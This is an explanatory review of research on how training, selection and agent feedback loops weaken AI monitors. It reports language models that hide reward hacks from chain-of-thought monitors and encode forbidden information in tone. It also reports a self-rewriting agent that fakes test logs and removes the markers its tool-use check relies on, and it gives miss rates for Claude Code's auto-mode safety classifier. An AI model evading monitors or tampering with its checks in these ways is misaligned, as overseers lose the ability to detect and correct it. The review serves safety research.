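The arithmetic of reinforcement learning gives one explanation. Suppose the model receives a prompt x, writes reasoning z and then an output y. In the simplest method, training changes the weights in the direction

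R(y) × [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z)],

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, and ∇ marks the change in weights that would raise it fastest. The reward R depends only on the output, but it multiplies both terms. Reasoning that tends to come before well-scored outputs therefore becomes more likely, even though no grader has seen it.

A less direct route runs through the weights that the model uses for both its reasoning and its output. The second term concerns only the output, but it changes these shared weights. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of training outputs to look good to a preference model (a model that predicts which answers people will like), which could also put some pressure on the reasoning. Using separate weights for reasoning and output would close this route but leave the first one open. Removing the reward from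 the reasoning would close the first route, but that reward also teaches the model to reason well.

How much the first route changes the reasoning depends on whether the model can clean up its output separately. Suppose half of the model's reasoning openly mentions a shortcut, and its outputs are acceptable 70% of the time after that reasoning and 90% of the time otherwise. Training gives one point for an acceptable output and subtracts 0.1 points per unit of KL divergence from the original model. If the model can freely change which outputs follow which reasoning, the best policy still mentions the shortcut about 44% of the time. If it can't, mentions fall to 12%. Training therefore puts little pressure on the reasoning of a model that can reason candidly and then write something presentable, which is good for the monitor, although the ability itself is not very reassuring.

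Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes a related argument about agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches a safety violation. If a violation gains G, the monitor catches it with probability p, and the penalty is F, then the violation earns more reward on average whenever G > pF. Reasoning that treats a safety rule as an obstacle, or finds an excuse to ignore it, then leads to more reward, so training can reinforce it even if the reasoning itself isn't graded. Baum adds that further training can make the agent better at avoiding detection, which lowers p. This analysis of incentives doesn't show how quickly a real model would respond to them, which is an empirical question.

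The measurements so far are mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the reward could depend on the reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Hacking-related vocabulary became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to have worked there, with any spillover from the output too small to detect. But counting mentions is a coarse measure, and spillover depends on what the output grader penalises. A grader that rewards hacks it misses gives the model no reason to stop mentioning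 them.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) examines an incident at OpenAI in which graders could see the reasoning of models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes. Redwood largely accepts OpenAI's conclusion that this exposure did little harm, but considers it very plausible that spillover from training on outputs does more harm. It also considers it very plausible that training on the outputs of earlier models does more harm, since a new model may inherit their flaws.

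The review also explains why such damage would be hard to find. OpenAI's evidence included a monitorability score that stayed fairly constant. Suppose the model had mentioned power-seeking goals in one of every thousand affected episodes, and training had taught it to stop. The average score would barely have changed, but the developer would have lost the statements it most needed to see. Redwood puts the chance that the accident suppressed anything like this at about 3%. The score would miss spillover from output training for the same reason.

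### Declines that no monitor caused

A developer who finds that a model's reasoning has become harder to monitor might wrongly blame spillover. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two stand-ins for monitorability at OpenAI. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, because a monitor can't read steps the model never wrote. The second is controllability, or how well the model can control what its reasoning shows. Some architectural changes and lower perplexity (better text prediction, learned in the first stage of training) improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise controllability.

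That first stage doesn't involve an overseer's verdict. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning. Better models may therefore become harder to monitor, no matter how carefully a developer shields the monitor.

The language of the reasoning can change too. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that reinforcement learning on checkable answers puts no limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from ordinary language, whereas training on worked examples does. In experiments, drift appeared when the task required behaviour that the original model couldn't produce. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward.

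These results limit what the output-only experiments can show about spillover. Comparing a model before and after training would mix up all these causes. To show that a particular penalty damaged the reasoning, a researcher has to compare the model with one trained the same way without the penalty, as Aether's researchers did for their detectors.

The most direct remedy tested so far is to train the reasoning to be informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* does this by increasing

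I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z),

where H measures uncertainty. This is the amount by which reading the reasoning Z reduces one's uncertainty about the output Y, for someone who already knows the prompt X. As *Monitorability Is Trainable* points out, the method requires no labels and no monitor, so there is no monitor for the model to learn to fool. It improved monitorability in models whose reasoning had deteriorated after compression, pressure from a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models with no such damage.

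Reasoning can be informative without being readable, since a private code could predict the output perfectly. The method therefore also penalises the model when the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs, which discourages it from giving old words new meanings. If Koller is right, the method may still reduce performance on the hardest tasks, where unusual language seems to be most useful.

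### A lie detector that only chooses the labeller

Developers can also use a monitor during training without putting its score in the reward. At the research organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested one such design, SOLiD, in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). SOLiD applies to preference learning, in which labellers compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the main model to score well with the reward model.

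SOLiD uses a lie detector, here a simple probe, only to decide who labels each answer. Suspicious answers go to expensive, trusted labellers who more reliably prefer the truth, and the rest go to cheap labellers who are easier to deceive.

This indirection usefully weakens the detector's influence, because the model never receives the detector's score and so can't raise its reward just by moving its activations away from whatever the probe measures. If the detector wrongly flags an honest answer, a trusted labeller can still prefer that answer. The final stage also has a KL penalty against large changes in the model's answers.

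But some pressure gets through. Suppose the detector catches 99% of the lies in the labelling data, trusted labellers always choose the truth, and cheap labellers choose the lie 80% of the time. Lies then win only 0.8% of all comparisons, but those the detector misses still win 80% of theirs. If the reward model can learn what those lies have in common, it will reward that kind of lie, and the main model will learn to produce it.

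FAR.AI's results suggest that something like this happened. At the strictest setting, the detector caught 99% of the lies in the data used for fine-tuning. After training, the rate of undetected deception was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. If the detector had still caught 99% of lies, neither rate could have exceeded 1%, so it must have missed at least 34% of the smaller model's lies and 14% of the larger one's. Pressure through the labels may not explain the whole drop, because a probe trained on prewritten text also does worse on a model's own writing.

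Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise that results improved with model size. Undetected deception fell with size in both the Llama and Qwen families whenever the detector caught at least 80% of lies, though the trend was noisier at lower detection rates. This is encouraging, because a larger reward model might have learned the cheap labellers' weaknesses more precisely, and a larger main model might have exploited them better. However, the task was fairly artificial, since anyone reading the conversation could identify the lie, and none of the models wrote out its reasoning.

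A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, replaces the trusted labellers with automatic rejection of any answer that triggers the detector. It performed almost as well in the main experiments, where false alarms were rare. But because the detector's output becomes the label, an honest answer that triggers it counts against the model. Much of the protection in the original design came from labellers who could overrule the detector.

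False alarms become more common when the detector's training data doesn't match the task. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on the task itself flagged 1.9% of honest answers from a Qwen model, while detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 43% and 67%. If 2% of answers were lies, trusted labellers would have to check as many as 67 in every 100 answers instead of about 4, and the detector would no longer save most of the labelling work. False-alarm rates were much lower for a Llama model, at 0.3% for the matched detector and 3.7% and 14% for the other two.

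### How strongly a monitor should influence training

SOLiD weakens the link between the monitor and the model, but a weak link may also do little to stop bad behaviour. Wong and colleagues measured this trade-off over the first twenty steps of training, before hacking took hold, by dividing the average size of the monitor's penalty by the rest of the reward. A higher ratio correlated with less hacking (−0.65). For probes, it also correlated, much more weakly (0.24), with more of the internal change that makes a probe unreliable. Dropping flagged answers had kept the model's internals from shifting, but it brought no benefit when the monitor was a language-model judge.

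Easier training problems reduced hacking without adding pressure on the monitor. When the model could solve 20% of the problems at the start, every unmonitored run ended in hacking. When it could solve 49%, only 60% of runs did, and the hacking began about 70 steps later on average. This is what we would expect from the reward formula in Aether's experiment, since a model has less to gain from a hack when an honest attempt usually succeeds. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, Wong and colleagues combined easier problems and a more sensitive threshold with either a stronger judge or a filter that dropped answers flagged by a probe. Agreement with wrong diagnoses fell by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole.

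A monitor can weaken even when the hacking stops. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs of the same coding task. When they used it as a penalty, it suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in seven new runs with the training data in a different order. The probe stayed accurate in the repeats, but in the new runs the model's internals shifted so much that the probe's score for the same text fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was about as large in runs with an ordinary probe, where hacking was common.

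## Selection above the learner: population-based training and self-rewriting agents

In the experiments above, the damage came from a model's own training. It can also come from a process that copies better-scoring models over worse ones, even if each model's training is harmless on its own. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) first demonstrated this.

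Krueger and colleagues consider systems that recommend news articles and are scored on how well they predict what readers will click. Such a system can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*.

An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner that wouldn't. The incentive to drive readers away is present whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. It is hidden from a system that learns from each click separately, because nothing in its training reflects who visits next. A hidden incentive is still present, and a change to the training process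 can reveal it even if the score is calculated the same way.

### A guess that pays off one step later

In the simplest test, a learner guesses two numbers at every step. Both targets, A and B, are random with an average of zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But whenever the guess for A exceeds 0.5, target B is exactly zero on the next step, so a guess of zero for B then has no error.

A guess of c for a target with mean zero and variance v has an expected squared error of v + c². Suppose both variances are normally 1. A learner that always guesses zero has a total error of 2. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for A has a total error of about 1.25, all of it on A, so there is an incentive to exploit the loophole.

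Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited the loophole. Each update depends on how a small change in the current guess would change the current error, and a guess for A that is closer to zero is always better on average. A high guess makes target B easier one step later, but no update accounts for that benefit.

The researchers then added *population-based training* (PBT), which trains many learners side by side and tunes them as they train. After each interval of a fixed number of steps, PBT replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Here it ranked learners by their error on the last step of the interval.

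Because the targets are random, each learner's guesses drift a little, and occasionally a guess for A rises above 0.5. If it stays there for two steps, the learner gets an easy target B and a good score, and PBT copies that learner. The copy includes the learner's guesses, so the high guess can spread even though gradient descent keeps pulling it down. Large populations often ended up exploiting the loophole, although the loss function hadn't changed. A larger population is more likely to contain a lucky outlier, and a shorter interval gives PBT more opportunities to copy it.

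### Playing against one's past self

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner's opponent is its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation is a failure because the learner is giving up reward now for more reward later.

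With PBT, large populations often learned to cooperate. Cooperation appeared even when PBT compared agents after every round, so it can't be explained only by longer comparisons favouring agents that invested early. An example adapted from the paper's appendix suggests another reason, which is that an agent's current reward partly depends on what it did before. Suppose five agents cooperate and earn 0 each. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so PBT copies it over another agent, which also earns 0.5 once. After that, both play against their own earlier defections and earn −0.5, while the cooperators still earn 0. PBT therefore copies cooperators over the defectors, and within a few rounds everyone is cooperating again.

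This effect can occur without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, again counting only the current round. An agent that mostly repeats its last action mostly gets −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so cooperation can look at least as good. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled into cooperating most of the time. This happened only with specially chosen starting conditions, so the result shows that short-sighted training can fail, but not how often.

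### The news feed, and an attempted remedy

A more realistic experiment simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in that topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. In each of 20 trials, the researchers trained 20 recommenders with PBT and 20 without it. PBT's only actions were to rank its 20 recommenders by accuracy every ten steps and copy the weights of the best over those of the worst.

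PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more in total. Better predictions alone would cause some of this change, so the researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy. The PBT recommenders had changed their readers more at accuracies above 60% but less below that, perhaps because only fairly good recommenders can benefit from these changes.

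Every article in the simulation changes its reader, so some shift is guaranteed, and the audience usually shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. The result is about how much PBT adds to that shift, and it held only when the initial audience was evenly mixed and readers came and went faster than their tastes changed.

The proposed remedy was *context swapping*, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives in that copy next. Investing in the future therefore helps a rival, which removes the advantage that led PBT to favour it. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level without PBT in both simple tests, although cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten learners and an interval of one.

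In the news simulation, context swapping failed. With PBT, the audience changed about as fast and as much as it did without swapping. Without PBT, swapping mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't suit this environment because copies of the environment come to have different readers, so a recommender that moves between them faces a different task each time. This is a serious limitation, because context swapping is needed in environments that the learner can change.

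### Withholding the long run on purpose

Google DeepMind later turned short-sighted training into a safety method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aimed it at reward hacks that need several steps, where an early action sets up a later one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action a in state s is

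r(s, a) + expected future rewards.

If a later reward depends on a sensor, for example, the agent can learn to tamper with the sensor first. MONA replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from a clever set-up whose point the overseer doesn't understand.

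In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. An overseer model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which were easy for its code to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on held-out tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better, although the overseer gave the same feedback.

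In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries alone. The right answer in the training data always matched the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally and an otherwise identical English teacher's finances with more doubt, then decided accordingly. The model trained with MONA made the best decisions possible without using nationality. The monitor probably did little to cause the hiding, because the results were much the same when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

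MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as hard-coding the expected answers. It can also rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first.

MONA's protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the result was used as the approval. Hacking came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. The paper ranks six ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the most outcome-dependent one, the overseer plays out the whole episode and passes back the final reward, which makes MONA ordinary reinforcement learning.

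### Choosing among MONA runs

Farquhar and colleagues didn't test what happens if developers train several MONA agents and keep the one with the best long-run outcome. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that this selection would reintroduce the incentive for a multi-step hack, because the incentive is hidden from each agent but still present in the outcome score.

The harm this does depends on how often the agents hack by chance. The MONA paper accepts that an agent can stumble on a multi-step hack without an incentive to seek one, but argues that this is much less dangerous than optimizing for it. That seems right for a single agent. But suppose that 2% of MONA runs contain such a hack and that the hack earns the top outcome score. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of twenty runs would then deploy an agent that hacks about 33% of the time.

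Choosing one agent out of twenty conveys little information, at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If the developer instead copies the chosen agent, varies the copies and repeats this many times, the procedure is PBT with MONA as the inner training. The selection process would then optimize over a longer horizon than the short-sighted agents it chooses among.

A developer could undo MONA even more simply, by choosing between training methods by their measured reward. In the programming experiment, ordinary training produced higher measured reward but worse code, so a developer who compared the two methods this way would drop MONA. Comparing them on the held-out tests would give the right answer, so developers can safely select by outcome if the agents couldn't influence how it was measured.

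### Agents that rewrite their own code

The variation between learners is mostly random in PBT, but in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) the agents write the variations themselves. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin version uses a benchmark score instead of a proof.

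It starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a language model whose weights never change. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, the parent edits its own code, and a benchmark scores the result. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score, but the score affects how often it becomes a parent. The chance is proportional to

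1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks that the agent solves and n is the number of working children it already has. With equal numbers of children, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20%.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, up from 20%. Much of this improvement was real, since the agent also solved 28.9% of the tasks on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in that run, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

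Before each edit, a separate model read the log of a failed attempt along with the benchmark's private tests and their results, then proposed one general improvement for the agent to make. An agent could in principle have used this feedback to hard-code solutions, but Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and code changes and found no sign of it.

### The agent that removed the markers

A smaller experiment did produce a hack. The language model sometimes faked its tool use. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which the model wrote a fake log of unit tests passing and, because the log stayed in its context, later treated its code as tested. The researchers set the system to fix this problem and scored each agent on three tasks. An agent earned up to one point per task for showing no faked tool use, and up to another point for using real tools in every call. The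 final score was the average across tasks, with a maximum of 2.

To detect faked tool use, the agent's program added special markers to the record whenever it actually ran a tool. The model saw these records, so it tended to copy the markers into its own text when it pretended to use a tool. The check searched the model's text for these markers.

The agents could not see the checking code while they edited themselves. Zhang and colleagues had hidden it because the agents hacked more often when they could see it. But the code that wrote the markers was part of each agent's own program, so the agents could read and change it. They had instructions to leave the markers alone.

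One lineage reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits. The last edit replaced the markers with a different format for recording tool use. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check found none, whether or not the model was still faking tool use. A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which makes the edit look like routine tidying. It may have been, but the selection process rewards the higher score whatever the intent.

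The best honest agent in the same 150-round run scored 1.67. It had improved its record of tool use and learned to delete claims about tools it hadn't run. The agent that disabled the check scored higher, so selecting on score alone would have favored it.

The researchers found the hack by reading the code. Sakana AI says the archive, which stores every edit and its parent, let them catch it quickly. But this hack was easy to spot because the score was suspiciously perfect, the lineage was two edits long, and the people reading the code had designed the markers. A similar edit in a lineage of eighty, with a score of 1.8, would have been much easier to miss.

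One lineage is weak evidence of how often this happens. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a broader experiment, in which coding agents repeatedly improved programs using public tests and researchers then measured the results on realistic tasks the agents had never seen. On a benchmark of code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimizations improved results on the public tests but not on the hidden tasks. On a benchmark of algorithm design, the figure was 46.8%. These figures may include ordinary overfitting as well as tampering, but either way the public score was no longer good evidence of a better program.

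### What the successors of 2026 changed

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agents could not change the evaluation or, in the main experiments, how parents were chosen. They also received the archive's past scores, and some wrote themselves a performance tracker and a long-term memory. The search is much more directed as a result. In one memory entry, an agent compared earlier versions of a paper-reviewing agent, noted that the latest accepted too many papers, and set a target rejection rate for the next.

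The researchers kept a separate set of test tasks for the final measurement, and in domains where overfitting seemed likely they also used a validation set to choose parents. The agents' gains carried over to the test tasks. However, the researchers acknowledge that withholding the test tasks doesn't stop agents from gaming the score used during the search.

A different successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changed how parents are chosen. It ranks an agent by the success rate of its whole family, meaning the agent and all its descendants, because an agent's own score poorly predicts what its descendants will achieve (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*). This is a sensible way to find agents that are good at improving themselves, but it also selects directly for long-run effects. If an agent made an edit that quietly disabled a check, the edit would raise the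 score of every descendant that inherited it, and each of those higher scores would improve the original agent's ranking.

Iacob and colleagues' own system evolves the evaluators along with the agents. It divides the search into periods, and in each one a fixed AI evaluator grades the agents while the system evolves candidate replacements. At the end of the period, a candidate replaces the evaluator only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. If one does, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. If each evaluator's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy, a replacement can be less accurate than its predecessor by at most 2η.

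The agents that edit the code can request results only on training examples. All selection uses a separate validation set, and nobody uses the test set until the search is over, which protects the final measurement. But every choice of parent and evaluator depends on the validation set, so repeated use can make its scores less reliable, as Dwork and colleagues described.

The system also reuses successful exploits. With a fixed evaluator, the search had produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The new system used the AI-written papers that got past one reviewer as test cases for the next, and gave reviewers credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. This is a useful idea, but it treats every AI-written paper that passed as a mistake, so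 a reviewer can earn credit by recognising the style of AI writing without getting better at finding errors.

It is hard to say how much the agents themselves improved where no objective test exists. Four AI reviewers accepted 5%, 40%, 86% and 31% of the papers from the best new writing agent, compared with 1%, 12%, 64% and 10% for the baseline. Acceptance rose with all four reviewers, including two from earlier work, but they disagreed widely about the same papers, and no human reviewed any of them. In mathematics, the best new proof-writing agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the new system's own grader on the panel, the new agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. These differences are small compared with the error bars, but the new agent's apparent advantage came entirely from the grader that had evolved alongside it.

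The most direct way to relieve the pressure is to stop scoring agents during the search. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* by combining useful mechanisms from several exploratory agents instead of choosing a winner. They report that coding agents can still improve themselves this way, at least in their setting. One reason they give for avoiding repeated scoring is adaptation to a particular benchmark. Without that scoring, the benchmark has no influence within a run, but it regains some if developers look at the final score, adjust the method and run it again.

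## Agent frameworks that send the verdict back: two designs from Anthropic

An agent framework can change what a model does without training it or selecting among copies of it, by putting a verdict on its work into its next prompt. Anthropic described two designs that do this in March 2026. One is a system that builds applications, with one model writing and another criticising. The other is auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Both return the verdict in the middle of the task so that the model being judged can try again.

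### Drift without training

Researchers call the risk *in-context reward hacking*. The model raises its score within one conversation, without any change to its weights. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) measured this on college application essays. One copy of GPT-3.5 edited an essay for five rounds. Before each round, another copy scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements. Separately, 23 paid annotators graded the essays by the same rubric, and none saw two versions of the same essay.

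The judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. After editing, the judge scored the essays much higher than the annotators did, and in the last round the annotators' scores fell while the judge's held steady. But a fresh copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the conversation, gave scores close to the annotators'. So the loop caused most of the inflation, and a developer could easily detect it by scoring the essays with a fresh copy.

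The inflation appeared when the two copies saw the same number of earlier rounds, and grew when that number rose from one to three. When one copy saw more rounds than the other, the gap between the judge's and annotators' scores was no longer statistically significant. The inflation also varied by criterion. Grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the annotators, but the annotators saw no lasting improvement in depth, detail or style. GPT-4 showed less of the effect, so the exact results probably don't carry over to current models.

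Pan and colleagues distinguish this from a related finding by Alexander Pan and others, who used a loop to make tweets more engaging and found that the tweets also became more toxic. The score in that experiment could be accurate about engagement even as the tweets became more toxic, because it didn't measure toxicity.

Tests can mislead a model in the same way a judge's opinion can. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected outputs of two public tests in each of 184 programming problems. A model wrote a program, saw one test it failed, and revised the program, up to eight times. A correct program fails only the two wrong tests, so any failure the model sees after writing one is misleading.

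GPT-5's first programs were correct 82% of the time. This fell to 71% after one round of feedback but recovered to 78% after eight, because GPT-5 often reversed its harmful changes when it next saw a correct test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct programs fell from 69% to 51% over the eight rounds, although it had improved steadily when all the tests were correct.

Some revisions were crude. When a wrong test treated 0 as prime, one model added a line to its prime-checking program that made 0 prime. More often, the models reinterpreted the whole problem so that the wrong test made sense, which is much harder to notice in the code. A model that trusts the tests it receives is arguably being deferential, so "hacking" may be the wrong word, but anyone relying on the tests still gets a program that passes more of them and works less well.

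Training can strengthen the habit. After Chen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3 8B to revise its code from feedback, such revisions rose from 229 to 855. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training data cut them to 85, though performance on a separate benchmark fell slightly.

### Four feedback paths in one harness

Anthropic's application builder is a *harness*, a program that gives a model its tools, prompts and sequence of steps. The engineer who built it had noticed that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is mediocre, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical is easier than making an agent critical of itself.

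In the first version, a generator built a web page from a short request. An evaluator opened the page in a browser, interacted with it, scored it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a detailed critique. The generator then produced another version of the page. The process ran for 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours.

The critique is the most obvious feedback path, and it gives the generator far more information than a rejection would. The generator also had instructions to refine its design if the scores were rising and to try a completely different one if they weren't. This makes the process a search guided by the evaluator's opinion.

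The scoring criteria also influenced the pages before there was any verdict, because both models had them in their prompts. Even the first version of a page was noticeably better than one made without the criteria, so part of the improvement didn't come from the critiques. The wording of the criteria had effects the engineer hadn't expected. For example, a phrase describing the best designs as "museum quality" pushed the pages towards one particular look.

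For complete applications, the engineer added a planner, which expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The generator then worked in sprints, one feature at a time. Before each sprint, it proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged revisions until they agreed on what would count as done. If the result fell below the threshold on any criterion, the sprint failed and the generator got a list of what was wrong.

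The model under judgement therefore helped to write its own test. In the MONA experiments, a model that wrote its own tests learned through training to make them trivial, but the generator wasn't being trained here. One sprint's agreement listed 27 criteria, which is only weak evidence against the generator having talked the evaluator into an easy test, because a long list of criteria can still be easy to meet. A better check would be to compare them with criteria that the evaluator had written alone.

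The last path goes through the engineer. Early evaluators would find a real problem, dismiss it as minor, and approve the work. The engineer read the logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote the evaluator's instructions. It took several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable. This path improves the gate because it brings the proxy score closer to what a person wants. It is also the only one of the four designed to have an effect that outlasts a run. But because the engineer used those logs to revise the instructions, agreement between the engineer and the evaluator on the logged examples is weak evidence of how well they would agree on new ones.

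### What the loop achieved

To test the harness, the engineer gave it and a single agent the same request, for a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to any input. The harness planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a program with a playable game, although a wall blocked part of the level and the character could overlap with a platform. The harness cost over 20 times as much to run as the single agent.

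That comparison covers only one request and changes several things at once, since the harness also had a planner, a longer specification and a much larger budget. With the same money, a developer could have run the single agent about twenty times. If each run had even a 10% chance of producing a working game, there would be an 88% chance of getting at least one, though someone would have to test the results to find it. I still expect the loop to do better on large programs, because repairs accumulate from round to round, whereas each fresh attempt introduces new bugs.

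The faults the evaluator caught are better evidence of its value. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and left the evaluation until the program was built. Asked for a music production program, this version ran for about four hours and cost $124. In its first review, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In its second, it found that the record button didn't capture any sound. The evaluator could establish these faults by using the program, and the straightforward way to satisfy it was to add the missing features. It was less useful for musical taste, since the model can't hear, and it was an unnecessary expense for tasks that Opus 4.6 could handle reliably by itself.

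The evidence on web design is less clear. Scores generally rose over the rounds, and later versions tended to be better, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Drift towards what the evaluator scores highly would explain this. The engineer had also given more weight to design quality and originality, because the model already did well on craft and functionality. If the essay results carry over to web design, the judge's scores are most likely to differ from human opinion on those subjective criteria.

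But a middle version would often be the favourite even without drift. If ten versions were equally good, the last would be the favourite only one time in ten. Either way, it makes sense to keep every version and have a person, or an evaluator that hasn't seen the earlier rounds, choose among them.

Sudden changes may also deserve a separate review. For a Dutch art museum, the generator spent nine rounds on a polished but conventional page, then scrapped it for a three-dimensional gallery that visitors walk through. The gallery impressed the engineer. An earlier version of *SpecBench* studied a safeguard that prompts an agent to criticise its own work, either at random or after a large jump in the score. This harness exists because agents are lenient with themselves, so an outside critic would be a better choice here.

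### A classifier in place of the permission prompt

Claude Code originally asked the user before running most commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped reading them closely. Auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced as a research preview, lets a second model decide instead.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model, the classifier, checks only some of the agent's actions. The agent can freely read files and edit those inside the project, since the user can review and reverse the edits later. The classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside servers, before they run. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it decides to block, it considers the action again, this time with reasoning.

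The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own text or its tool results. It decides whether the user authorised the action, and the agent's explanations might mislead it. The classifier did worse on real cases when Anthropic included the explanations and tool results. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

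In the application builder, the two models shared criteria and negotiated through files. Here, the agent gets the classifier's verdicts, but its arguments don't reach the classifier. The essay experiment is some evidence that this helps, since its scores drifted mainly when the author and judge saw the same history.

Anthropic measured these error rates:

| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
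|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions the first step had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

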